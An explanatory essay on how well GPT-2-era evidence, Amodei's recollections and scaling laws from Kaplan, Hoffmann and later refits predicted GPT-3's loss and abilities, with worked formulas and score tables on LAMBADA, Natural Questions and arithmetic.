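The GPT-2 paper says the model's performance at translation surprised the researchers, because they had deliberately filtered other languages out of the training text. The 10 megabytes of French that remained were about 500 times less than other researchers normally used for translation without paired texts. So the team had not foreseen this ability in their own model, let alone in a larger one. The result is consistent with the conjecture, which only requires that the text contain some demonstrations, but the conjecture evidently gave them no idea how many would be enough.

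The summaries are the best evidence that GPT-2 could infer a task from text. Its score dropped from 21.40 to 15.03 without the "TL;DR:" prompt, so the prompt changed what the model was doing. Scores that rise with model size are weaker evidence that it inferred tasks, since a larger model might also improve by storing more facts and word associations.

### What OpenAI expected of larger models

The paper comes closest to a claim about larger models when it remarks that GPT-2 underfits WebText. GPT-2 predicted its training text only about as well as new text, and both improved together as model size increased. A model that had mostly memorised its training text would have done much better on that text. GPT-2 evidently had more to learn from WebText, so it was reasonable to expect a somewhat larger model, or a longer training run, to reach a lower loss. Radford and colleagues don't say how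 much lower, or how this would affect translation or trivia.

"Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners" acknowledges that GPT-2's zero-shot performance is "far from use-able" in practice and that the model would undoubtedly do no better than chance on many practical tasks. Even in question answering and translation, the paper reports that models begin to beat trivial methods only when they are large enough. Knowing about GPT-3 makes it much easier to read this finding as encouragement to build larger models.

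Radford and colleagues also had doubts about the architecture. GPT-2 predicts each token from the earlier ones only, whereas BERT, another large language model of the time, uses the text on both sides of a word. They planned to fine-tune GPT-2 on standard benchmarks, and they wrote that it was unclear whether its extra data and capacity could make up for the disadvantage of using text from only one side. Their question concerned fine-tuning on benchmarks, so it doesn't show a general doubt about scaling. But it suggests that OpenAI did not already know in 2019 that enlarging this one architecture would be enough.

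OpenAI goes further than the paper in its announcement of 14 February 2019. Its stated hypothesis is that, because the tasks are a subset of general language modelling, "we can expect performance to increase further with more compute and data". It adds that others had published similar hypotheses.

This is a prediction about models that did not yet exist. It would have been wrong if larger models with more data had done no better at these tasks. But it was a safe prediction, because scores had generally risen across four model sizes and it only extended that trend. OpenAI doesn't say how much performance would increase or how much compute and data this would take. The prediction is also not limited to enlarging one architecture, since a gain from extra data alone would support it. And the reason OpenAI gives is weaker than it looks, as the French example shows.

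OpenAI also lists possible applications, including writing assistants and more capable dialogue agents. Such products did come, but the list describes what people could build with systems like GPT-2 and doesn't include a prediction of how large a model would have to be to become good enough.

If OpenAI had published an expected LAMBADA score for an 8.3-billion-parameter model in February, outsiders could have compared it with a result within the year. OpenAI mentions in its later post that NVIDIA had already trained a GPT-2 model that large, more than five times the size of the original.

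In 2020, Brown and colleagues at OpenAI described GPT-2's way of doing tasks as far inferior to fine-tuning. They cited its 4% score on trivia questions and its CoQA score, which by then was more than 35 points behind the best system. They thought the method needed substantial improvement before it could be practical.

### Dario Amodei's recollections

Dario Amodei, who co-wrote the GPT-2 paper and is now chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, remembers having a more definite expectation. In February 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, that he still held a hypothesis he had formed in 2017 and written up in a document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". He recalls arguing in it that clever new techniques matter little compared with a few basic factors. He thinks he listed seven: the amount of compute, the quantity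 of data, the quality and breadth of the data, the length of training, a training objective that can keep making use of more compute, and two factors related to the numerical stability of training.

The document's date is uncertain. Amodei places it in 2017 but also says that GPT-1 had just come out when he wrote it, and OpenAI released GPT-1 in 2018, according to Big Technology's *The Making of Dario Amodei* (2025). These dates may not conflict. In an earlier interview, *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, he told Lex Fridman that he first saw GPT-1's results in 2017, which is plausible for someone working at OpenAI, and he may have used "come out" loosely. Either year would put the document before GPT-2.

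The missing text is a more serious problem than the date. Web searches turn up no published version, though a copy could exist in court exhibits or news archives. Without the text, outsiders can't check whether the 2017 or 2018 version contained the seven ingredients Amodei lists today, or whether it included anything about what a larger model would be able to do. Amodei says it wasn't specifically about language models and also covered robotics and game-playing systems.

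Even if Amodei remembers the document correctly, its claim differs from the one usually credited to it. The hypothesis includes better data and a better training objective among its ingredients, so progress from either would be consistent with it, and Amodei now counts the gains from reinforcement learning in its favour as well. It would count against the hypothesis if a new method brought large gains that more compute and data could not. The hypothesis is therefore a substantive claim, and some researchers at the time would have rejected it. But it doesn't imply that OpenAI could get to GPT-3's abilities by enlarging GPT-2 and changing nothing else.

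In the same conversation with Patel, Amodei says that when he first saw the scaling in 2019, he considered it "50/50". He doesn't say exactly what the odds were on. He goes on to give 90% for AI reaching the level of "a country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years, so he may have meant something that ambitious, or only that scaling would keep working. His 2023 account in *Improving AI* (Amodei and Midha, 2023) is more confident. Discussing the reception of GPT-2, he says he saw no reason for the pattern to stop and that predicting the next word "just absolutely has to work".

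Amodei could have held both views if he was sure that larger models would keep improving but unsure how far. His memory may also have changed between the interviews. Big Technology describes him as "relatively restrained" when GPT-2 came out, which fits the 50% odds better, but that description is also retrospective, written six years later. Odds of 50% would deserve credit if nearly everyone else's were far lower, as Amodei says they were. To check that, we would need odds that he and others recorded in 2019, but his are from 2026.

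OpenAI's spending is better evidence of what its leaders expected. According to Big Technology, they gave Amodei 50 to 60% of the company's computing power to build GPT-3, at a cost of tens of millions of dollars. They made this decision before they had the result, and they probably wouldn't have made it if they had thought the gains would stop at 1.5 billion parameters. It shows that they expected larger models to be considerably better, but not which abilities they expected those models to have.

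Amodei does not claim to have foreseen specific abilities, and he is easier to believe here because the admission does nothing for his reputation. In 2023 he told Patel, in *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO) — The hidden pattern behind every AI breakthrough*, that loss is sometimes predictable to several significant figures but that specific abilities are very hard to predict. While working on GPT-2 and GPT-3, for example, he could not tell when models would learn arithmetic or start to write code. He also told Midha that GPT-3's ability to write simple Python programs had surprised him. His team had not tried to teach it to do so, and he estimated that Python made up between 0.1% and 1% of the text they had collected.

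## Scaling laws and what they predict about loss

Dario Amodei was referring to scaling-law forecasts when he told Patel that loss is sometimes predictable to several significant figures. To make such a forecast, researchers train a series of models that share an architecture but differ in size, amount of training text, or both. They fit a power law to the losses and extrapolate it to a larger scale. A power law is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes, which makes it easy to extend. Researchers then test the forecast by training a model at the larger scale and comparing its loss with the prediction.

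Most of the difficulty lies in the ladder, the series of smaller models used to fit the law. A model's loss also depends on hyperparameters, the settings of the training program. One of these is the learning rate, which controls how far the program adjusts the parameters at each step. A badly chosen setting raises the loss, which can be mistaken for an effect of model size. *Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs* (2026) therefore trained each combination of model size and data under several settings and fitted the law only to the lowest-loss run for each combination.

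### From data to size and compute

Hestness and colleagues measured how loss changes with the amount of training data. For language, they trained models on between 0.1% and 40% of a dataset of about a billion words. Loss fell in proportion to the amount of text raised to the power −0.066, so ten times the text cut it by about 14%. The models trained on the largest portions began to show higher loss than this trend predicted. The team attributed this to poor settings, and retuning closed much of the gap. They also expected loss to stop falling eventually, because some error is unavoidable, but none of their models for real applications had reached that point.

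Kaplan and colleagues extended the method to model size and training compute, using transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters. They found a separate power law for each quantity, valid when the other two are not in short supply:

L = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

L = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095

L = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050

Here L is the loss, N the number of parameters (excluding the table that converts tokens to numbers), D the number of training tokens, and C the compute in petaflop/s-days, where one petaflop/s-day is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Ten times the parameters lowers the loss by 16%, ten times the data by 20%, and ten times the compute, if allocated well, by 11%. Loss on books and Wikipedia fell in parallel with loss on text like the training data, but stayed higher by a roughly constant amount. LSTMs, an older architecture, predicted the early tokens of a passage as well as transformers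 did but did worse on later ones.

All three formulas predict that loss keeps falling toward zero, so each must fail at some point, and Kaplan and colleagues estimated roughly where. Their compute law eventually predicts a lower loss than their data law allows. The two laws cross at about 10⁴ petaflop/s-days, a trillion parameters and a loss of 1.7, though the team warned that the scale of the crossing could be off by a factor of ten either way. They placed it many orders of magnitude beyond their own experiments. In FLOP it is about 8.6 × 10²³, less than three times what GPT-3 needed. A year or two later, DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter Gopher used two-thirds of the compute at the crossing.

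### The formula of 2022, worked through

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, put size and data into one formula with a floor. They worked at DeepMind and trained more than 400 transformers, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. Their formula is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- L is the loss the formula gives for a model with N parameters, now counting all of them, trained on D tokens.
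- E is the irreducible loss, which even a perfect predictor would have.
- A/N^α is the cost of having only N parameters. A sets how large this cost is, and α how quickly it shrinks as the model grows.
- B/D^β is the cost of having trained on only D tokens, with B and β in the same roles.

The fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For a model with GPT-3's 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, this gives

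L = 1.69 + 406.4/(1.75 × 10¹¹)^0.34 + 410.7/(3 × 10¹¹)^0.28 = 1.69 + 0.061 + 0.251 ≈ 2.00

For GPT-3, the shortage of text adds about four times as much to the predicted loss as the shortage of parameters. Chinchilla, the model that Hoffmann and colleagues trained to test their analysis, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its limited size adds 0.083 to the predicted loss, slightly more than GPT-3's, and its limited data adds 0.163, much less than GPT-3's. With the formula's constant term, the total is about 1.94.

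These constants were slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the losses from the colours of the dots in a published graph and repeated the fit. They obtained E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. The original fitting program had stopped before it found the best values, as one of the lead authors confirmed, and rounding β to two decimals added more error. The table gives the loss under both sets of constants.

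| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Cost of limited size | Cost of limited data | Loss, 2022 constants | Loss, refitted constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 0.061 | 0.251 | 2.002 | 2.009 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.993 | 2.000 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.937 | 1.974 |

The order of the models is the same in both columns, but the refit roughly halves Chinchilla's lead. It also changes whether a larger model trained on 300 billion tokens could match Chinchilla. With the 2022 constants, even an infinitely large one would have a loss of 1.941, slightly worse than Chinchilla's. With the refitted constants, its loss would be 1.949, comfortably below Chinchilla's refitted loss, and about 2 trillion parameters would be enough to match Chinchilla. All these figures are for models trained on DeepMind's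 text with DeepMind's tokens, so the 2.00 for GPT-3 is not comparable with the loss OpenAI recorded.

Gopher is a fairer comparison for Chinchilla than GPT-3 because it used about the same amount of compute as Chinchilla, while GPT-3 used just over half as much. Hoffmann and colleagues had estimated from smaller training runs that the best model for Gopher's compute budget would have between 40 and 70 billion parameters. Their runs comparing model sizes at fixed budgets stopped at 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, so this was an extrapolation by a factor of nearly 200. They trained Chinchilla at the upper end of the estimated range, and it had a lower loss than Gopher on all 19 kinds of text they compared, from legal opinions to computer code.

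This was a better test than a fit to known losses, because the team had to commit to a size before training. But they published the forecast together with its result, and they tested which model would have the lower loss rather than the exact loss. Besides the changes in size and data, Chinchilla had a different optimiser (the rule for adjusting parameters), a slightly different tokenizer and mix of text, and higher-precision arithmetic in part of the training. In a trial on a 680-million-parameter model, the new optimiser and higher precision lowered the loss on their own, so some of Chinchilla's advantage can't be credited to the scaling law.

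Chinchilla did better than Gopher, though it was four times smaller, had nearly the same design, and used the same compute. Anyone who took "scale" to mean the number of parameters would have predicted the opposite. The claim that scale predicts loss holds only if scale includes the amount of training data, so a forecast that mentions only model size is incomplete.

### Two straight lines that disagreed

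A laboratory can also use the formula to decide how to divide its compute between model size and data. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, so with a fixed budget, doubling the model's size halves the amount of text it can be trained on. At the best division, a little extra compute would lower the loss by the same amount whether it went to size or data. The best size therefore grows in proportion to compute raised to the power β/(α + β). *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) points out that when α and β are nearly equal, the best number of tokens per parameter, which was 20 for Chinchilla, hardly changes with the budget.

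Kaplan and colleagues had estimated an exponent of 0.73 for how the best model size grows with compute, against about 0.50 for Hoffmann and colleagues. With a thousand times more compute, an exponent of 0.73 calls for a model about 155 times larger and only 6.5 times more text, while an exponent of 0.50 calls for about 32 times more of each. Most of the largest models of 2020 to 2022 were trained on around 300 billion tokens regardless of size, but by the later analysis a model of GPT-3's size should have had about 4 trillion. Hoffmann and colleagues also tested the two recommendations directly by training a model of each recommended size with 10²¹ FLOP. Their 2.8-billion-parameter model reached a lower loss than the 4.7-billion-parameter model that followed Kaplan and colleagues' recommendation.

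Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning-rate schedule, a plausible explanation that proved mostly wrong. The learning rate normally falls towards the end of training, but the 2020 runs used a schedule meant for 130 billion tokens, even when the researchers measured the loss much earlier. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) imitated the 2020 method on models of 5 to 901 million parameters, then corrected one thing at a time. They started from 0.88, the exponent Kaplan and colleagues had before adjusting for batch size. The table shows their results on one of two datasets, and each row includes the corrections in the rows above it. R² measures how closely the points follow the fitted line, with 1 a perfect fit.

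| Correction | Exponent for the best size | R² of the fit |
|---|---|---|
| None (imitation of the 2020 method) | 0.86 | 0.998 |
| Count the compute of the last layer | 0.70 | 0.998 |
| Shorten the warm-up | 0.60 | 0.994 |
| Tune the optimiser for each model size | 0.52 | 0.998 |

The last layer turns the model's internal numbers into probabilities for every token in the vocabulary. It accounts for little of a large model's compute, but leaving it out understated the compute of the smallest models by up to 90%. During the warm-up at the start of training, the learning rate rises gradually from near zero. The warm-up lasted about 1.6 billion tokens for every model, which was longer than the optimal length of the entire training run for the small ones. Small models therefore had to train on more text than was optimal just to finish the warm-up, which made the optimal amount of text seem to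 grow very slowly with compute. The last correction mainly concerned the batch, the amount of text processed between adjustments to the model. With the half-million-token batches used in 2020, the small models got only a few hundred adjustments. The 2022 remedy, matching the learning-rate schedule to each run, moved the exponent only from 0.60 to 0.57. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, still attributes the 2020 error to extrapolating from unfinished training runs.

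Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached the same conclusion by a different method. They assumed the 2022 formula was true, used it to simulate losses for models of the sizes studied in 2020, and left the token tables out of the parameter count, as the 2020 study had. The simulated data gave exponents of 0.74 to 0.78. They then trained five tiny models, the largest with 4.6 million parameters, and got 0.49 when they counted all the parameters and 0.74 when they left the tables out. With the tables left out, the true relation at these sizes isn't a power law, but it curves so gradually that a short stretch of it looks straight on a log-log plot.

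The two explanations give different weight to how parameters were counted, and they may not be fully compatible, but both trace the error to the smallest models. In the table above, the wrong exponent fits the points as closely as the corrected one, so a close fit doesn't show that an exponent is right. R² measures scatter around the line, and an error that shrinks steadily as models grow tilts the line without adding scatter. The 95% interval didn't reveal the error either, since it ran from 0.82 to 0.90 around the estimate of 0.86, well above 0.50.

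Hoffmann and colleagues' 2022 study had a similar problem. It used three methods to estimate how compute should be divided between model size and training data. The method based on the formula gave an exponent between 0.454 and 0.455, an interval so narrow that Besiroglu and colleagues calculated it would have taken about 600,000 training runs. The fitted constants also implied about 70 tokens per parameter, whereas the other two methods implied about 20, the ratio used to train Chinchilla. The narrow interval and the disagreement between methods showed that the constants were wrong. When Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the formula, its results agreed with those of the other two methods.

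### How small the ladder can be

Many researchers have concluded that models below about 100 million parameters are too unreliable for fitting scaling laws, but Lourie and colleagues think these models were badly tuned. They fitted the 2022 formula to models of 4 to 34 million parameters, used models of 67 to 134 million for validation, and tested the result at 268 million. At each size they drew hyperparameter settings at random and kept the best. With 4 settings per size no law was visible, and with 16 the results were still too noisy for a reliable estimate. A law appeared with 64 settings but extrapolated poorly, and 256 settings gave an accurate one.

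Small models need more tuning because good settings are rarer for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. The choice of which parameters to count made little difference compared with tuning. Pearce and Song's apparently conflicting result addresses a different question, since changing how parameters are counted may change the recommended division of compute even when the formula still forecasts loss well.

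The search takes relatively little compute, because a single run with a billion parameters uses as much as 65,536 runs with 4 million. But it could also hide a failure of the scaling law. Lourie and colleagues advise that if no scaling law emerges, something is probably wrong with the hyperparameters, the model or the code, and Hestness and colleagues reacted similarly when their models drifted off the line. Researchers who always blame the tuning would never discover that the law itself was wrong. That risk is limited here because the researchers chose settings by their loss, not by how well they fitted the curve, and because they left the models with 268 million parameters out of the fit, so those models' losses could have fallen off the curve.

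They passed at 268 million, eight times the size of the largest model in the fit. The errors compound at larger sizes. Lourie and colleagues drew separate samples of 128 runs at each size and fitted a law to each sample. The laws agreed near the data but diverged further out because their estimates of the irreducible loss varied greatly. This can change practical conclusions, as when the team compared two transformer designs that differ in where each layer rescales its numbers. The design that was worse at every tested size would eventually overtake the other if each had its own irreducible loss, but never if both had the same one. The team could not tell from the small models which assumption was right.

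*Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports a similar weakness in extrapolating from the original 2022 data. The formula describes those losses well when fitted to all of them, but when the researchers fitted it only to the runs that used less compute, its predictions for the larger runs got worse as the gap in compute widened. OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's loss, made with a formula of the same family, is therefore stronger evidence that such formulas extrapolate than a good fit to a series of small models would be.

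### Where the law itself runs out

The irreducible loss, which is the loss that would remain with infinite parameters and infinite text, is the least certain part of the formula because nobody measures it. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated it at 1.69. Its closeness to 1.7, the loss at which Kaplan and colleagues expected their laws to break down, is probably luck, since the two teams used different text and vocabularies, and the refit raised the 1.69 estimate to 1.82. The higher estimate leaves less room for scaling to reduce the loss. Chinchilla's loss is 0.16 above it, compared with 0.25 above the original estimate. Under the refitted constants, halving the remaining distance takes roughly 50 times as much compute, even when the compute is divided perfectly between parameters and text.

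The formula also treats every token as new, and it was fitted to runs in which the models saw less than one full pass of their data. By the 2022 analysis, a model with a trillion parameters needs about 21 trillion tokens, and one with ten trillion needs over 200 trillion. A laboratory that runs out of text has to repeat some of it, but the formula has no term for the value of repeated text. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) addresses this problem. It first refits the constants, because the 2022 values didn't apply to its collection of web pages, and gets a loss floor of about 1.87 and a value of 0.353 for both exponents.

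So the constants describe a particular mix of text as well as an architecture. The rule that model size and data should grow equally is more robust, since Hoffmann and colleagues found nearly the same exponents on web pages and on computer code. But the best number of tokens per parameter can change, and Besiroglu and colleagues cite work in which better text called for fewer of them. If a company improves its data between one model and the next, the curve it fitted no longer applies, and scale alone doesn't explain why the new model beats the forecast, if it does. Companies also have reasons to ignore the rule. It minimises loss for a given training budget, but a smaller model trained for much longer is cheaper to run, as *Agentic Large Language Models* notes.

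Better measurement also won't fix the lack of theory behind these laws. Kaplan and colleagues admitted that they had no solid theory for any of their laws, and that without one it is hard to know when to trust the laws. Hoffmann and colleagues offered a partial justification for the shape of their formula, but they saw a slight bend in their data that a pure power law doesn't allow, and they suspected that their recommended models were still too large.

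### What a forecast of loss leaves out

A laboratory that knew its next model's loss to three digits would still not know what the model could do. The formula puts the losses of Chinchilla and Gopher only 0.06 apart, or 0.03 with the refitted constants. Hoffmann and colleagues tested both models on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, and Chinchilla averaged 67.6% to Gopher's 60.0%. Chinchilla scored 18 points higher in conceptual physics (67% to 49%) but less than 3 points higher in high-school physics. The two models tied at 41.1% in machine learning, and Chinchilla scored lower in college mathematics (32% to 37%), formal logic, econometrics and a test of moral judgement. Some of these drops may be due to chance, since each subject has few questions, but the formula could not have been used to predict which subjects were at risk.

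Results on other tests were just as uneven. Chinchilla beat Gopher by almost 11 points on a set of reading questions from high-school exams and by 3 points on LAMBADA, but the two models scored the same on a test of everyday physical knowledge. When both models wrote freely, their text was about equally toxic.

Kaplan and colleagues wrote in 2020 that smooth improvement in loss might hide seemingly qualitative changes in ability. They compared loss to the size of an economy, which can grow smoothly for decades without showing which technologies are behind the growth. Forecasting a model's abilities requires connecting loss to the score on each task separately, using models that already show some sign of the skill. If every model in the series fails a task, the loss curve does not show whether the next model will succeed, or which of two such tasks will be solved first.

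## GPT-3 as the first large test

OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3 on 28 May 2020, fifteen months after GPT-2. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, while the largest comparable model until then, Turing-NLG, had 17 billion, so researchers could compare trends fitted to small models with results from a much larger one. Loss had fallen smoothly as models grew, and a model that does tasks from a prompt has to hold many skills in its parameters, so Brown and colleagues thought it plausible that the ability to do such tasks would show similarly strong gains with size. They gave no expected score, and they published the hypothesis together with the result.

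The forecast for loss was the power law that Kaplan and colleagues had published earlier in 2020. The GPT-3 models followed it for another two orders of magnitude in compute, with only small deviations. This is good evidence for the loss claim, though all ten people who wrote the scaling-law paper also co-wrote the GPT-3 paper, so they were testing their own forecast.

### What changed and what stayed the same

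For GPT-3, OpenAI kept GPT-2's pretraining task, basic layer design, parameter initialization and tokenizer. GPT-3 was about 117 times larger and took thousands of petaflop/s-days of compute to train, compared with tens for GPT-2. The main change to the architecture was that every other layer had sparse attention, which uses only part of the preceding text.

GPT-3's training data differed from GPT-2's in type as well as amount. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), a report on a workshop, gives 40 gigabytes of text for GPT-2 and 570 for GPT-3. A larger version of WebText, GPT-2's dataset, supplied 22% of GPT-3's training text, and filtered pages from Common Crawl, a general archive of the web, supplied 60%. Books and Wikipedia made up the rest. The workshop's participants found it remarkable that GPT-3's abilities came only from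 a larger model and more data. The architecture was nearly the same, but this explanation omits the change in the type of text.

Training on more web text also exposed GPT-3 to more leaked test questions. OpenAI tried to remove them before training, but a bug left some in, and retraining the model would have cost too much. OpenAI later estimated that the leaks made little difference on most tests. It also dropped five of GPT-2's language-modelling tests because the training data contained much or all of their text. It kept Penn Treebank, which predates the modern web, and GPT-3 reached a perplexity of 20.5 on it, down from 35.8 for GPT-2.

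The comparison least affected by all these changes is between the eight models that Brown and colleagues trained on the same mix of text. They tested each model with no worked examples (zero-shot), with one (one-shot), and with as many as would fit, usually 10 to 100 (few-shot). Where they could, they chose the number of examples by trying several numbers on separate questions and taking the best. The table gives some of the scores, in percent.

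| Parameters | LAMBADA, zero-shot | LAMBADA, few-shot | Natural Questions, zero-shot | Natural Questions, few-shot | Removing stray symbols from a word, few-shot | Two-digit addition, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 42.7 | 22.0 | 0.6 | 1.7 | 0.1 | 2.0 |
| 350 million | 54.3 | 40.4 | 1.8 | 4.5 | 0.3 | 4.1 |
| 760 million | about 60 | 63.2 | 2.7 | 7.9 | 2.2 | 3.5 |
| 1.3 billion | 63.6 | 57.0 | 4.4 | 9.7 | 4.2 | 4.5 |
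| 2.7 billion | 67.1 | 78.1 | 6.0 | 13.2 | 6.6 | 8.9 |
| 6.7 billion | 70.3 | 79.1 | 5.8 | 17.0 | 11.0 | 11.9 |
| 13 billion | 72.5 | 81.3 | 7.8 | 21.0 | 27.3 | 55.5 |
| 175 billion | 76.2 | 86.4 | 14.6 | 29.9 | 67.2 | 100.0 |

The model sizes are unevenly spaced. Up to the seventh model, each is at most three times the size of the one before, but the last is more than 13 times the size of the seventh. A score that rises steadily with size can therefore appear to jump at the last model.

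### The extrapolation nobody published in 2019

GPT-2's four LAMBADA scores were public from February 2019. Anyone could have extended them to 175 billion parameters, but nobody seems to have published the result. The best-fitting straight line through all four, with N the number of parameters in millions, is

accuracy = 14.9 + 15.5 × log₁₀(N)

which gives 96% at N = 175,000. But the gains were already shrinking, so a careful forecaster might have used only the two largest models:

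accuracy = 63.2 + 10.2 × log₁₀(175,000 / 1,542) ≈ 84%

Another option was to fit a power law to the error.

| Forecast or result for 175 billion parameters | LAMBADA accuracy |
|---|---|
| Straight line through all four GPT-2 models | 96% |
| Straight line through the two largest | 84% |
| Power law in the error, all four models | 82% |
| Power law in the error, two largest | 79% |
| GPT-3, zero-shot | 76.2% |
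| GPT-3, one-shot | 72.5% |
| GPT-3, few-shot | 86.4% |

GPT-2 was tested without worked examples, so GPT-3's zero-shot result is the fair comparison. All four forecasts were too high. The log-linear trend from the GPT-2 abstract was too high by 20 points. The power law fitted to the two largest GPT-2 models was too high by less than 3 points, which is good for an extrapolation over a hundredfold increase in size, but a forecaster in 2019 had no strong reason to prefer it to the others.

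The few-shot result came from a different version of the test. The ordinary version doesn't indicate that one word must finish the sentence, so a model may give probability to longer continuations. Brown and colleagues turned the passages into fill-in-the-blank questions and put solved examples in the prompt, from which the larger models could infer the task. If someone had forecast 84% without specifying the prompt, people could have disagreed about whether the forecast succeeded, since it was within 3 points of the few-shot result but 8 points from the ordinary one.

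GPT-2's best LAMBADA score also depended on its filter for common words. Brown and colleagues mention such filters only as an earlier solution and don't report using one for GPT-3. If they used none, the matching GPT-2 score is 52.66%, which is available for only one model size and so can't show a trend. The filtered GPT-2 scores are close to those of the smaller GPT-3 models. GPT-2 scored 63.2%, and the GPT-3 model with 1.3 billion parameters scored 63.6%. But better training text may have made up for the missing filter, in which case the agreement is partly coincidental.

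Sceptics had also cited LAMBADA as evidence. Earlier in 2020, Yonatan Bisk and others noted that doubling the size of the best model had raised the score by only 1.5 points, and argued that expanding hardware and data by orders of magnitude was "not the path forward". At that rate, a model ten times larger than Turing-NLG, which scored 68.0%, would score about 73%. GPT-3's zero-shot score was 3 points higher than that. Bisk and others were nearly right about the rate, but GPT-3's result called into question their judgement that such gains weren't worth pursuing, and Brown and colleagues thought scaling was still promising.

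### Three comparisons that the data complicate

Results on the other GPT-2 tests are harder to extrapolate because the published text gives few scores for the smaller models and because the change in data affects those tests more.

On CoQA, a set of questions about documents, GPT-2 scored 55, and GPT-3 scored 81.5 zero-shot and 85.0 few-shot. The zero-shot score is the closer match because GPT-2's prompt contained only the document and the conversation about it. One GPT-2 score can't show a trend, but a version of GPT-3 with 1.3 billion parameters, slightly smaller than GPT-2, scored 65.3 zero-shot. About 10 of the 26 points gained therefore can't be due to model size and must come from the data, the longer training or the way of testing.

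For Natural Questions, GPT-3's few-shot score is the right one to compare with GPT-2's, since GPT-2's prompt included solved questions. The smallest GPT-2 model got about 0.8% and the largest 4.1%. Those two scores imply about 10% at GPT-3's size if each tenfold increase in size adds the same number of points, and 87% if each multiplies the score by the same factor. GPT-3 got 29.9%, and a forecaster could not have known from two data points which curve to use. Part of the gain came from changes other than size, since the GPT-3 model with 1.3 billion parameters already scored 9.7% few-shot, more than twice the largest GPT-2 model's score. The full GPT-3 scored about seven times as high as the largest GPT-2 model, but roughly three times as high as this smaller model, which had the same data and prompts.

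French-to-English translation is the weakest comparison of the three. With example translations in the prompt, GPT-2 scored 11.5 on BLEU and GPT-3 scored 39.2, above the best earlier systems that had learned without paired translations. But OpenAI had deliberately removed other languages from GPT-2's training text and left them in GPT-3's, where they made up 7% of the words. If that share holds for the 570 gigabytes of web pages, GPT-3's data contained about 40 gigabytes of text in other languages, as much as GPT-2's entire dataset. Size also helped, since translation scores rose steadily with size among the eight GPT-3 models. But the GPT-2 models had seen almost no French, so extrapolating from their scores could not have predicted how well a model trained on much more French would translate.

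### What no trend line had named

The worked examples became more useful as the models grew. On Natural Questions they added about 1 point for the smallest model and 15 for the largest. On LAMBADA they lowered the smallest model's score by 21 points, presumably because the format was unfamiliar, and raised the largest model's by 10. The effect was clearest on a puzzle in which the model must recover a word that has random symbols or spaces inserted between its letters. GPT-3 solved 8% of these without examples and 67% with a hundred, while the smallest model solved almost none either way.

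*The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) calls learning a task from examples in the prompt surprising and says this ability was mostly absent in GPT-2. Results from smaller GPT-3 models suggest that this is slightly overstated. At 1.3 billion parameters, examples already doubled the score on Natural Questions. The benefit of examples also didn't always grow with model size. On TriviaQA, another trivia test, examples added 16 points at 13 billion parameters but only 7 at 175 billion. They added little at any size on a test of everyday physical knowledge and on school science questions.

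Brown and colleagues had hypothesized that learning from prompts would improve with scale, so they had at least guessed the direction of this trend, but they made no such prediction about arithmetic. They wrote ten arithmetic tests, each with 2,000 random problems, and accepted only exact answers. In the few-shot test of two-digit addition, no model with 6.7 billion parameters or fewer scored above 12%. A straight line through the scores at 2.7 and 6.7 billion gives 14% for the next model and 23% for the largest, but those models scored 55.5% and 100%. With a single example, the 6.7-billion-parameter model did better, at 19.6%, but the next model still scored far higher, at 73%. With 2,000 problems, the sampling error is about 1 point, so chance doesn't explain the difference.

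On three-digit addition and subtraction, the 13-billion-parameter model still failed more than 90% of the time, while GPT-3 got 80% of additions and 94% of subtractions right. GPT-3 solved about 25% of four-digit problems, 10% of five-digit problems, and 29% of two-digit multiplications. It was much less accurate than a pocket calculator, but it had been trained to predict the next word, not specifically to do arithmetic.

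GPT-3 might have memorised the answers to arithmetic problems. To check, the team searched the training text for the 2,000 three-digit additions in two common formats and found 17 of them. They also noticed that the model often failed to carry a 1, which they took as a sign that it was calculating. Readers soon objected to both arguments. A sum can occur in text in many other forms, such as a diet plan that adds up calories, and a model that had memorised single-digit sums and applied them column by column would also fail to carry. But a model that never carried could not get 100% on two-digit addition, as GPT-3 did. The errors show that GPT-3's method broke down on longer numbers, but they don't show what the method was.

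The models still failed at other tasks, and nobody could have predicted which ones from the loss curve either. No model could reverse the letters of a word, although GPT-3 solved about 40% of the easier anagrams. On WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 scored 49.4%, no better than chance, even after the team tried several wordings.

### Was it surprising?

Gwern, who did not forecast GPT-3 but wrote its best-known defence, admits that it surprised him. He writes in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that he had thought the curves were starting to bend in the models between GPT-2 and GPT-3, and that further scaling might be hard to justify by 100 billion parameters. Instead, the loss kept falling along the curve. He was more impressed by what he calls meta-learning, the ability to pick up a new task from a few examples, which the curve did not show. He doubts that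 anyone could have foreseen GPT-3's range of abilities from its scores on Penn Treebank or LAMBADA.

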